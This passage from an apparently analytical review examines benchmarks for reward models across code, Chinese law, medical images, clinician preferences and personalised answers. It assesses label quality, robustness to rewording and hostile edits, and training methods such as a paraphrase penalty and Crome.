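| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 82.9 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM (generative) | 79.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (generative) | 39.1 | 20.2 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 27.9 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | | | |
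| AceMath-72B-RM | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 79.9 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 69.1 |
| **Code** | | | | | | |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| **Themis-RM** | | | | | | |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
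| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 79.3 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are largely unusable for criteria other than correctness, and often no better than chance. That conclusion fits the mathematics models, which do well on correctness but score between 53% and 62% on most other criteria. It is too harsh on the best general models, which get about three-quarters of the memory, readability and security pairs right. No existing model scores above 67.1% on speed.

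The correctness scores also hide a weakness on code from GitHub. AceMath-72B-RM was right on 97% of pairs from DebugEval, a set of buggy and repaired contest programs, but on only 58% of the correctness pairs from GitHub. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B fell from 98% to 76%. Unclear requests and doubtful labels could explain part of the gap. Themis-RM-32B scored 93% on the same GitHub pairs, so a model can learn to predict the labels. But it was trained on labels produced by the same process, so its score does not show that the labels are right.

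Some of the low scores are probably poor measures of the models' judgment. LMUnit chose the better program in only 7% of memory pairs. Without ties, it would have preferred the worse program in the other 93%, so it more likely often gave both programs the same rating. Paul and colleagues attribute generative models' low scores to such coarse ratings, which these models gave to one program at a time. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 got just 68% on the easy pairs with planted bugs, where most models exceed 90%. It was also suspiciously weak on the original items in reWordBench, so an error in running it may be the cause in both cases.

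Scores vary less by language, and they are easy to misread because each language has a different mix of pairs. AceMath-72B-RM scored 79% in Go and 61% in C#, but the lower score has little to do with C# itself. All 188 C# pairs come from the new GitHub collection, and the model's accuracy on GitHub pairs in all languages implies an expected score of about 59% for the same mix of criteria.

### How much of Themis-RM's lead is familiarity

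Themis-RM is a family of six discriminative reward models built from the Qwen3 language models. Paul and colleagues trained them first on about 110,000 general preferences and then on about 354,000 pairs of programs. They made two additions to the Bradley-Terry loss, one to preserve the model's ability to predict the text of the chosen answer and one to discourage extreme scores. Removing both lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's performance from 89.8% to 87.2%.

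The training data closely resemble the benchmark. They include about 127,000 GitHub pairs, produced by the same process but from earlier dates and different projects, and the training portions of three datasets that also supply test pairs. Together, these sources supply 76% of the benchmark. Paul and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with test prompts, which prevents memorisation but leaves the two sets alike in style and labelling.

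The remaining sources offer a fairer comparison with Athene-RM-70B, the strongest existing model.

| Criterion | Source of the test pairs | Similar source in Themis-RM's training? | Athene-RM-70B | Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | GitHub | Yes | 79.9 | 93.2 |
| Correctness | DebugEval | No | 96.0 | 98.3 |
| Speed | Pie4Perf | Yes | 63.0 | 82.8 |
| Speed | EvalPerf | No | 74.5 | 86.3 |
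| Readability | GitHub | Yes | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Readability | NoFunEval | No | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| Security | GitHub | Yes | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| Security | CodePrefBench | No | 80.9 | 96.0 |

Themis-RM keeps a clear lead in speed and security on datasets absent from its training, although its training data included other insecure programs with machine-written repairs. Its readability lead shrinks from 13 points to 5, which is within the margin of error for NoFunEval's 128 pairs. Both models do badly on these pairs, and no model of any size exceeds 67%. Either the changes in these pairs are unusually subtle or the two datasets are based on different ideas of readable code.

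### Leaving out languages and criteria

To test how well skill carries over between languages, Paul and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on separate sets of 50,000 pairs, varying only the languages the pairs came from.

| Training pairs | C | C# | C++ | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 85 | 83 | 84 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 85 | 86 |
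| Java only | 80 | 79 | 80 | 75 | 88 | 82 | 81 | 79 |
| Python only | 72 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 74 | 83 | 86 | 84 |

Each column contains the same test pairs, so differences in difficulty between languages do not affect the comparison. Python training carried over almost completely to JavaScript and Ruby, which, like Python, do not require programmers to declare variable types. It carried over much less to the five languages that do, where accuracy was 13 to 15 points lower than with training on all languages. The Python-trained model's accuracy ranges from 70% to 86% across languages, although Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small for all these models.

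A second experiment trained the model on one criterion at a time.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | **90.3** | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed only | 74.9 | **82.7** | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory only | 70.0 | 67.8 | **83.7** | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | **71.1** | 67.7 |
| Security only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | **87.3** |
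| All five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

Paul and colleagues call the transfer to unseen criteria strong because the resulting models beat most existing ones. That comparison uses overall averages, which include the criterion each model trained on. When a criterion is left out of training, the best score on it is at most 3 points above that of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and it is 9 points below on correctness and 13 below on readability. First-stage training on general preferences could also account for some of the transfer.

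A model trained on all five criteria was more accurate than the specialised models, even on the one criterion each of them had trained on. The gain was largest for readability, where accuracy rose from 71% to 86%. Averaging the weights of the five specialised models worked much less well, giving 77% accuracy overall. One likely reason is that these models scored on very different scales, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows.

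These experiments measure breadth of skill, not robustness to changes in the answers.

### Hostile edits and forty candidates

To measure robustness, Paul and colleagues used a test from *Aletheia*, in which Venkatkrishna and colleagues edited correct and incorrect solutions to contest problems based on known biases of language-model judges. Three kinds of edit make incorrect programs look better, and three make correct programs look worse. These edits are therefore more like reWordBench's misleading comments than the milder changes in the audit, which found few losses in code.

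In another evaluation, reward models ranked 40 programs written for the same contest problem. The two measures are how often the top ten include a fully correct program and how closely the whole ranking follows the share of tests each program passes (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The table averages results for C++, Java and Python.

| Reward model | Benchmark, all pairs | Correct program in top ten | Rank correlation | Accuracy under hostile edits |
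|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 91.8 | 97.9 | 0.51 | 82.2 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 89.8 | 95.4 | 0.44 | 73.4 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 79.1 | 95.3 | 0.44 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 91.1 | 0.38 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 78.4 | 74.5 | 0.27 | 60.5 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 81.2 | 27.3 | 0.02 | 53.4 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 79.3 | 85.1 | 0.19 | 52.1 |

The hostile edits come closest to measuring robustness, but Paul and colleagues give no accuracy on the same programs before editing, so readers cannot calculate how far it fell. The ranking results help a little. Skywork-Reward-V2 usually placed a correct program in its top ten, so its 57% on the edited programs suggests that the edits substantially reduced its accuracy. Athene ranked programs no better than chance, so its 53% may only mean that it could not judge such programs even before the edits. Its poor ranking is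 surprising, because it scored 85% on pairs of contest programs, and could again come from an error in running the model.

Paul and colleagues report state-of-the-art robustness to hostile edits. This holds for their two largest models, but CodeScaler has no models of similar size to compare them with. At 8 billion parameters, Themis-RM and CodeScaler are equally accurate under the edits, and at 4 and 1.7 billion CodeScaler is about 2 points ahead. CodeScaler specialises in judging the correctness of contest programs. Learning to judge speed, readability and security as well therefore seems to have broadened what Themis-RM can assess without making it harder to mislead.

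Increasing Themis-RM from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised its score by 2 points on the benchmark and by 9 under hostile edits. Themis-RM-0.6B and CodeScaler-8B have almost the same benchmark score but are 21 points apart under the edits, so the benchmark score is a poor predictor of this kind of robustness.

*Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), which surveyed open reward models for code in September, notes that most can score only finished programs, so they cannot guide a policy while it generates code.

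### Results from another team

In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark in October on generative reward models with about 7 billion parameters, showing each model both programs at once. Seven existing models scored between 59.7% and 70.1%, well above the 43% to 45% that Paul and colleagues measured for generative models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that rated each program separately. The two teams tested different models, but the contrast supports the view that coarse ratings caused many of the earlier failures. Specialised training as a judge brought little benefit, since the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 67.7%, higher than four of the seven.

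Su and colleagues' prompt did not say which criterion mattered. This probably explains only a small part of the gap to Themis-RM-8B, which lost just 1.6 points when its prompt listed all five criteria instead of naming the relevant one. But a judge that had not been trained on such pairs might depend more on the instruction.

Training on code preferences raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on Themis-CodeRewardBench by 13 points, to 80.7%. The same training added only 6 points on the code portion of RM-Bench and 1 point on that of JudgeBench, which has just 73 code pairs. About two-fifths of the 24,201 training pairs came from the collection that Paul and colleagues had released for Themis-RM, so part of the larger gain may come from familiarity with the kind of pair Themis-CodeRewardBench uses.

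## Law, medicine and personal preference

Programmers can usually run two files to see which one works, even if they disagree about which is more readable. Most questions in law and medicine can't be checked this way, so the label depends on an expert's judgment. Even an expert needs to know something about a particular user to judge what that user would like.

A low score in these domains can have at least three causes. The reward model may be too sensitive to wording or layout. It may lack knowledge that the comparison requires. Or other qualified people may dispute the labels.

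### Pairs of answers about Chinese law

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law. The 41 tasks fall into five levels.

| Level | Pairs | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | Recite an article of a statute |
| Understanding | 228 | Put the events of a case in order |
| Analysis | 377 | Identify what the two sides dispute |
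| Decision | 296 | Predict a prison sentence |
| Writing | 124 | Draft an indictment |

Most of the questions come from the team's own collection and the rest from legal exams and an existing benchmark, and each has a reference answer. About 30 language models answered the questions, and annotators with legal knowledge wrote scoring criteria. The team paired high-scoring answers with clearly lower-scoring ones. For 182 of the pairs, the scores come from fixed rules. In sentence prediction, for example, an answer loses one point out of 100 for each month it differs from the reference sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the other answers against the criteria. Master's students in law then checked the pairs, and a pair stayed in the benchmark only if the student agreed with the automatic scores.

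The order of the two answers can influence a generative judge's verdict, but it cannot affect a discriminative model, which scores each answer separately. Huang and colleagues therefore had the generative judges assess each pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% this way. The average does not show how often the swap changed a verdict. A judge that scores 80% may be right on 80% of pairs in both orders, or right on 60% in both orders and inconsistent on the other 40%.

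| Judge | Kind | All pairs | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General language model | 86.9 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General language model | 83.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Generative reward model | 78.3 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Discriminative reward model | 78.1 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
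| Qwen3-8B | General language model | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| LegalOne-8B | Legal language model | 74.7 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative reward model | 70.9 | 68.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 63.7 |

General-purpose language models ranked highest, and Huang and colleagues call them the most robust choice for judging legal answers. "Robust" can only mean accurate across different legal tasks here, because the team didn't test changes to the answers' wording or layout. The ranking also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size, because the leaders are almost certainly much larger than the specially trained reward models, none of which has more than 8 billion parameters. At that size, the two best reward models beat the general-purpose Qwen3-8B by about 2.5 points.

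Missing knowledge explains a good part of the errors. Adding the reference answer to the prompt raised accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 80.5% to 88.7% for GPT-5.2, and from 77.8% to 86.1% for Qwen3-14B. The labels stayed the same, so disputed labels cannot account for these gains. But a reference answer supplies more than legal knowledge. Nearly half of the decision pairs ask for a prison term, and the label depends on which prediction is closer to the reference, though the law alone rarely determines a term to the month. GPT-5.2 gained 15 points on decision tasks, perhaps largely because the reference answer included the exact term. Reference answers helped less in writing tasks, where prompts are on average 27 times as long as in the knowledge tasks, and they made GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 less accurate there.

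Legal specialisation brought uneven results. LegalOne-8B beat Qwen3-8B by 7 points on knowledge but trailed it by 16 on writing. Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on about 39,000 legal pairs labelled by GPT-5.2. Starting from Qwen3-8B, the generative version reached 79.0%, but the discriminative one only 73.0%. Both versions improved on an older starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 5 to 7 points.

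In Huang and colleagues' own results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on a huge public collection of general preferences, scored 5 points higher than the discriminative model trained on legal pairs. This casts doubt on their suggestion that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

The chosen answers are on average a third longer than the rejected ones, and nearly twice as long in decision tasks. A reward model that scores longer answers higher could therefore gain accuracy without being any better at judging the law. Repeating the test with pairs of equal length would show whether this happens.

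### What disputed labels do to a score

Huang and colleagues had annotators judge 5% of the pairs independently. They agreed on 79% of these pairs, or 84% without ties. Claude Opus 4.7 thus matches the labels more often than the annotators matched each other. This is possible because agreement between two people is not the highest score that a judge can reach. If each annotator picks the right answer with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

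$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement of 84% implies that $p$ is about 0.91. A perfect judge would match 91% of one such annotator's labels.

LegalRewardBench's labels should be better than that, because a person and an automatic scorer had to agree on each of them. If the scorer is right with probability $q$, the share of correct labels among the pairs that survive is

$$\ell = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

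The annotators agreed with the automatic preference 86% of the time when ties are excluded, which implies that $q$ is about 0.94 and $\ell$ is above 0.99. These estimates are too optimistic because the annotators used the same criteria as the scorer and probably shared some of its errors. On writing tasks, they also saw the scorer's reasoning. The check covered only 5% of the benchmark, or about 67 pairs, so the agreement figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Claude's score of 91.8% with reference answers is stronger evidence that the labels leave room for improvement above 86.9%.

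The effect on measured accuracy is easy to work out when the reward model's errors are independent of the labels' errors. A model that is right on a share $m$ of the pairs will have a measured accuracy of

$$a = m\ell + (1-m)(1-\ell) = (1-\ell) + (2\ell-1)\,m$$

If 90% of the labels are correct, a perfect model scores 90%. A real 10-point gap between two models shrinks to 8 points, as does a real 10-point drop under perturbation. Disputed labels can therefore make a good reward model look less accurate than it is and a fragile one look more robust.

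Discarding pairs where the annotator and the scorer disagree reduces this problem, but it also removes questions on which lawyers differ. A reward model's score on the remaining pairs probably overstates how well it would judge contested ones.

Another benchmark has the same name. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built 1,220 pairs of answers from 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The better answer must rely on the documents in the prompt, or decline to answer if they are insufficient. Language models labelled all the pairs. When the team rebuilt the pairs from other models' labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed. These labels look more consistent than the students' judgments of Chinese law, but language models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

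Franzone and colleagues also found that differences in answer length distorted their results. They scored each answer by the probability a language model assigned to it. Summing the tokens' log probabilities favours short answers, because each additional token lowers the total, so they used the average log probability per token for their legal pairs.

### Judging answers about medical images

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, as judges of medical answers. None is a discriminative reward model, so the results do not carry over directly to text-only reward models.

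Each of the 1,026 cases has a medical image, a question about it and two answers. The images range from X-rays to tissue slides and cover 13 organs or body regions. To make the questions hard, the team kept only those that fewer than three of five small models could answer, and medical professionals then reviewed them. Twelve larger models answered the questions, and the team randomly picked two answers to each.

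Three general practitioners picked the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity (such as noticing subtle signs of disease), responsiveness (a clear reply to the question) and overall quality. The majority decided uncertain cases.

OpenAI's o1 matched the doctors' overall verdict most often, in 68.9% of cases, followed by Qwen2-VL-72B with 65.3%. The five medical models scored between 51% and 58%, not far above chance, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Most models also agreed with the doctors only about 55% of the time on accuracy, so differences in taste about presentation don't fully explain the low scores. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

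One printed example suggests that judges may not be using the image well. The question is what a scan of the blood vessels in an eye shows about the retina's condition. One answer reports abnormal vessels, and the other explains that the scan shows vessels that supply oxygen and nutrients. GPT-4o preferred the second answer, but it explained its choice by describing what such scans can show in general, not what this one shows. Such an error would reflect a lack of ability rather than sensitivity to wording.

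Some of the labels may also be doubtful. The two answers in each pair come from randomly chosen models, so some pairs are probably about equally good and the choice between them is nearly arbitrary. The annotators were general practitioners, but specialists normally read tissue slides and eye scans. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample, but this is always true when three people choose between two options.

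Ding and colleagues report no perturbation test, so their results don't show whether swapping or rewording the answers would change a judge's verdict. The better answer comes first in 51.3% of cases, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the same position.

Text-only judges also differ from doctors, partly in how strict they are. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five language models with doctors on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a written criterion. The doctors marked 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5 marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer, while the largest open models marked more than the doctors. A strict judge may still rank two answers as a doctor would, because strictness can lower both scores. Disagreement on single criteria is therefore only weak evidence that a judge ranks pairs of answers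 wrongly.

### Preferred medical answers and safe ones

Even when doctors agree on which answer they prefer, that answer may not be the safer one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians chose between answers without knowing which language model had written them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

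The table covers about 5,200 comparisons with ratings for both answers. It compares each clinician's preference with the same clinician's ratings.

| The preferred answer's rating was | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54% | 61% |
| The same | 42% | 37% |
| Lower | 4% | 2% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but the table supports a narrower claim. When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful than the other, they preferred it 93% of the time, and when they rated one as more accurate, they preferred it 97% of the time. These figures may be too high, because someone who likes an answer may also rate it more generously. The larger problem is ties, where the preference must reflect something other than the safety rating. In a fifth of all comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety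 criteria.

Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (0.59 versus 0.55, where 1 is perfect prediction). All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap a great deal. Elhassan and colleagues count completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable in medicine because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

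The comparison between language models is weaker evidence because the models did not all answer the same questions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most preferred model, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were −1 or lower, the study's threshold for a clinically meaningful failure. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred, was 7.2%. Part of this gap may reflect the difficulty of the cases each model answered.

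The ties have a direct consequence for benchmarks whose labels are preferences. Suppose that a reward model reproduced the clinicians' harmlessness ratings exactly and guessed whenever two answers had the same rating. It would match

$$54\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 42\% = 75\%$$

of the preferences. A perfect judge of harm could thus look mediocre, and to score higher it would have to learn what else clinicians like. If that includes length, a policy trained on the scores would learn to write longer answers that are no safer. Med-RewardBench partly avoids this by collecting a verdict on accuracy as well as an overall one, but it has no separate verdict on harm. A medical benchmark that aims to measure safety needs labels for safety itself.

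### One user's preferences

A correct label seems even harder to define for personal preference. *Personalized RewardBench* solves this by specifying what each user wants. It contains 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society, each from a different user. An existing dataset supplies each user's earlier posts and a list of about five things a good answer should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each question. It was given the list and instructed to follow it for the chosen answer, and instructed to write something that did not meet the user's needs for the rejected one.

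One list includes communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer encourages an open, structured conversation, while the rejected one gives narrowly technical advice. Either answer could be sensible for someone else.

This design lets annotators label preferences they do not share. They rated how well each answer covered the user's list, on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of choosing the answer they liked. Chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and rejected ones about 1.5. The intended answer scored higher in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs and tied in the other three.

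That strongly supports the labels but doesn't measure agreement between people, because the five annotators rated different parts of the dataset. The team also had answers rewritten when an annotator found fault with them. The users never chose between the answers, so the labels show which answer fits the written list, not which one the user would have picked.

The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 72.4% in arts and entertainment, 75.9% in lifestyle and 75.5% in society. No model reached 76%, mainly because the standard test shows the reward model only the question and the answers, without the user's list or the earlier posts. When Gemini 3 Flash received the list and the posts, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are consistent.

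Reward models can still beat guessing because some of what a user wants is what most people want. Annotators also rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness. The answers differ in style too, and a simple classifier given only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. Most of the reward models scored between 60% and 75%, so style could account for much of their advantage over chance, although the benchmark's developers take the classifier's failure to exceed 65% as evidence against a stylistic shortcut.

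Adding a user's earlier posts directly to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of what the user would probably want, accuracy returned to the level without any posts and often exceeded it. Reward models therefore use a record of someone's preferences poorly, but standard tests do not measure this skill because they include no such record.

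This is the only one of the three main benchmarks here with a perturbation test, which rewords answers as described in the discussion of reWordBench. Rewording changed the accuracy of six discriminative reward models by between −2.1 and +0.8 points. That result shows little sign of fragility, but the accuracies before rewording do not match the main results. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the paper gives an average of 62.0% in one place, but its scores in another place average 68.5%. This 6.5-point difference is about three times the largest change from rewording.

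### Rankings across domains

Several of these models also have scores on general benchmarks. The table compares their RewardBench 2 results, from Liu and colleagues, with their results in law and personal preference, where the last column is the average of the three domains.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | LegalRewardBench | Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 70.9 | 68.5 |
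| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.1 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 71.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 74.6 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 64.3 | – | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 83.0 | 74.6 |

Model rankings change in law. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads GPT-4o by 19 points on RewardBench 2 but trails it by 4 on LegalRewardBench. There, it also falls 7 points behind the Qwen version trained on the same preference pairs and scores level with a Llama model less than half its size.

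Language may explain much of this. LegalRewardBench is in Chinese, and the Qwen models come from a Chinese company. In M-RewardBench, translation alone lowered discriminative models' scores by more than 8 points on average. Without an English version of the legal pairs, one cannot tell how much of the Llama model's low score comes from weak Chinese and how much from weak legal judgment. Neither weakness would be evidence that the model had overfitted to general benchmarks.

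Few of the models tested as judges in Med-RewardBench have comparable scores on other benchmarks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are level on RewardBench 2, a text benchmark that does not test how well a model reads a scan. On Med-RewardBench's medical images, Claude scored 60.3% and GPT-4o 52.1%. That 52.1% may be too low, since GPT-4o's scores for the 13 body regions average about 56%.

Differences between reward models nearly disappear when the task is to predict personal preference. The scores of the three Llama-based Skywork models span 20 points on RewardBench 2 but less than 2 on Personalized RewardBench. A better reward model has little chance to score higher when the prompt lacks the information that determines the answer.

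## Whether training for robustness on one test helps on others

If a reward model's weaknesses share a cause, such as relying too much on a text's surface features, then training that removes one weakness should reduce the others. Attempts to repair reward models are therefore a second way to test whether losses on different benchmarks share a cause. But a repair can also raise several scores just by adding good training data, so improvement on several benchmarks is not proof of a common cause.

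### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Wu and colleagues tried a repair of this kind alongside reWordBench. They trained a reward model on the rated answers in HelpSteer2, had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer, and penalised the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ with rating $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, training minimises the average of

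$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10, so a disagreement between the two scores is penalized ten times as heavily as an equally large error in the first score.

They compared this with data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more answer with the same rating. Suppose the rating is 3, and the model scores the answer 3.4 and the paraphrase 2.6. The augmentation loss is 0.32, the same as if the model had scored both 3.4. The penalised loss is 6.56 when the scores differ and 0.16 when both are 3.4, so only the penalty directly rewards consistency.

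The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's original items, then on the altered items, with the drop in brackets.

| Category | Standard training | Data augmentation | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 (15.3) | 93.0 → 80.8 (12.2) | 90.5 → 82.6 (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 (16.6) | 67.5 → 54.6 (12.9) | 66.4 → 57.7 (8.7) |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 (9.2) | 79.8 → 72.6 (7.2) | 78.9 → 73.1 (5.8) |
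| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 (20.7) | 85.2 → 67.0 (18.2) | 84.9 → 69.1 (15.8) |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, but a smaller drop isn't necessarily an improvement, since a model that guessed on every item would have no drop at all. In Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on altered items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. In Chat Hard, where Wu and colleagues report that the method roughly halves the drop, more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the originals.

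Which model is better therefore depends on the inputs it will score. On these figures, the penalised model is more accurate in Chat if over 42% of its inputs resemble the altered items, and in Chat Hard if over 54% do. In Safety it is less accurate on both the original and the altered items. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no safety examples, though they point out that it has no code or mathematics either.

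They also argue that accuracy on altered items better reflects quality, since overfitting may inflate the original scores. That argument is weak here because nobody had tuned the standard model to RewardBench. The accuracy lost by adding the penalty was therefore probably real, though some of it may have come from cues such as length.

The results do support a common cause in one respect, because the model learned something broader than tolerance of paraphrases. Subtracting the published drops from the original accuracies shows that the penalty raised accuracy on paraphrased items by only 0.5 points in Chat and lowered it by 4.0 in Chat Hard. On all the other changes, which the model had never seen in training, accuracy rose by 4.5 points in Chat and 4.0 in Chat Hard. A stronger penalty also reduced the drop from one of the "ignore" templates, a change unlike a paraphrase.

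Wu and colleagues then used both reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, and in one experiment trained a policy on the picks. Llama-3-70B, as judge, preferred the results from the penalised model in up to 59% of comparisons. To rule out a preference for longer answers, they repeated the test on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The penalised model's win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 selection on two sets of prompts and 52% for the trained policy. Each figure is based on 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is about 6 to 10 points and the 52% is not evidence of a benefit. The judge had also written the training paraphrases, and no people compared the answers.

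### Crome: what should and should not change a score

A paraphrase penalty trains a reward model to ignore changes in wording, but the model can satisfy it by becoming less sensitive to all changes. Crome, the training method that *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduced in June 2025, adds examples of differences that should affect the score.

The developers, most of them at Google DeepMind, started with about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback collection. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, listed five attributes that cause an answer to be good, such as factual accuracy. Gemini then rewrote answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the developers trained the reward model to prefer the better version in each of these *causal* pairs.

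For the *neutral* pairs, the developers attached two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so any remaining difference in length or polish should not affect the score. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(\Delta)$ the Bradley-Terry confidence that results from it, the loss for a neutral pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

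The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by three points. The method doesn't require a list of irrelevant features, and its training data includes none of reWordBench's changes. The developers dropped new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judged correctly and confidently, which left them with about 3.5 times as much data as they started with.

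The table compares Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar amount of data by mixing answers to different questions. All the models are based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Training | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores each answer** | | | |
| Standard | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |
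| **Compares two answers** | | | |
| Standard | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome shows almost the reverse of the paraphrase penalty's pattern. The version that scores each answer gained 8.3 points in accuracy on reWordBench and 6.3 on RewardBench, so the gap between them shrank by only 2 points. Most of the gain seems to come from better general judgment, which also helps on altered items. The version that compares two answers gained 12.7 and 6.6 points, which suggests extra robustness more clearly. Both gaps are rough because the two benchmarks average over different mixes of items. Crome's developers also used a version of reWordBench with only 23 changes and GPT-4o as the paraphraser, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

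Crome's losses were small. It scored slightly lower than standard training on new UltraFeedback pairs, the kind of data it had learned from. On RewardBench, its scoring version was 1 point below standard training in Chat and 3 points below RRM in Chat Hard. It improved most in Safety, the category where the paraphrase penalty did worst, rising from 69.3% to 84.1%.

Part of Crome's advantage comes from the language model that writes the extra pairs. With Gemma 3 27B in place of Gemini, the comparing version's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2. The developers present the remaining lead as evidence that the method does more than pass on a strong model's knowledge.

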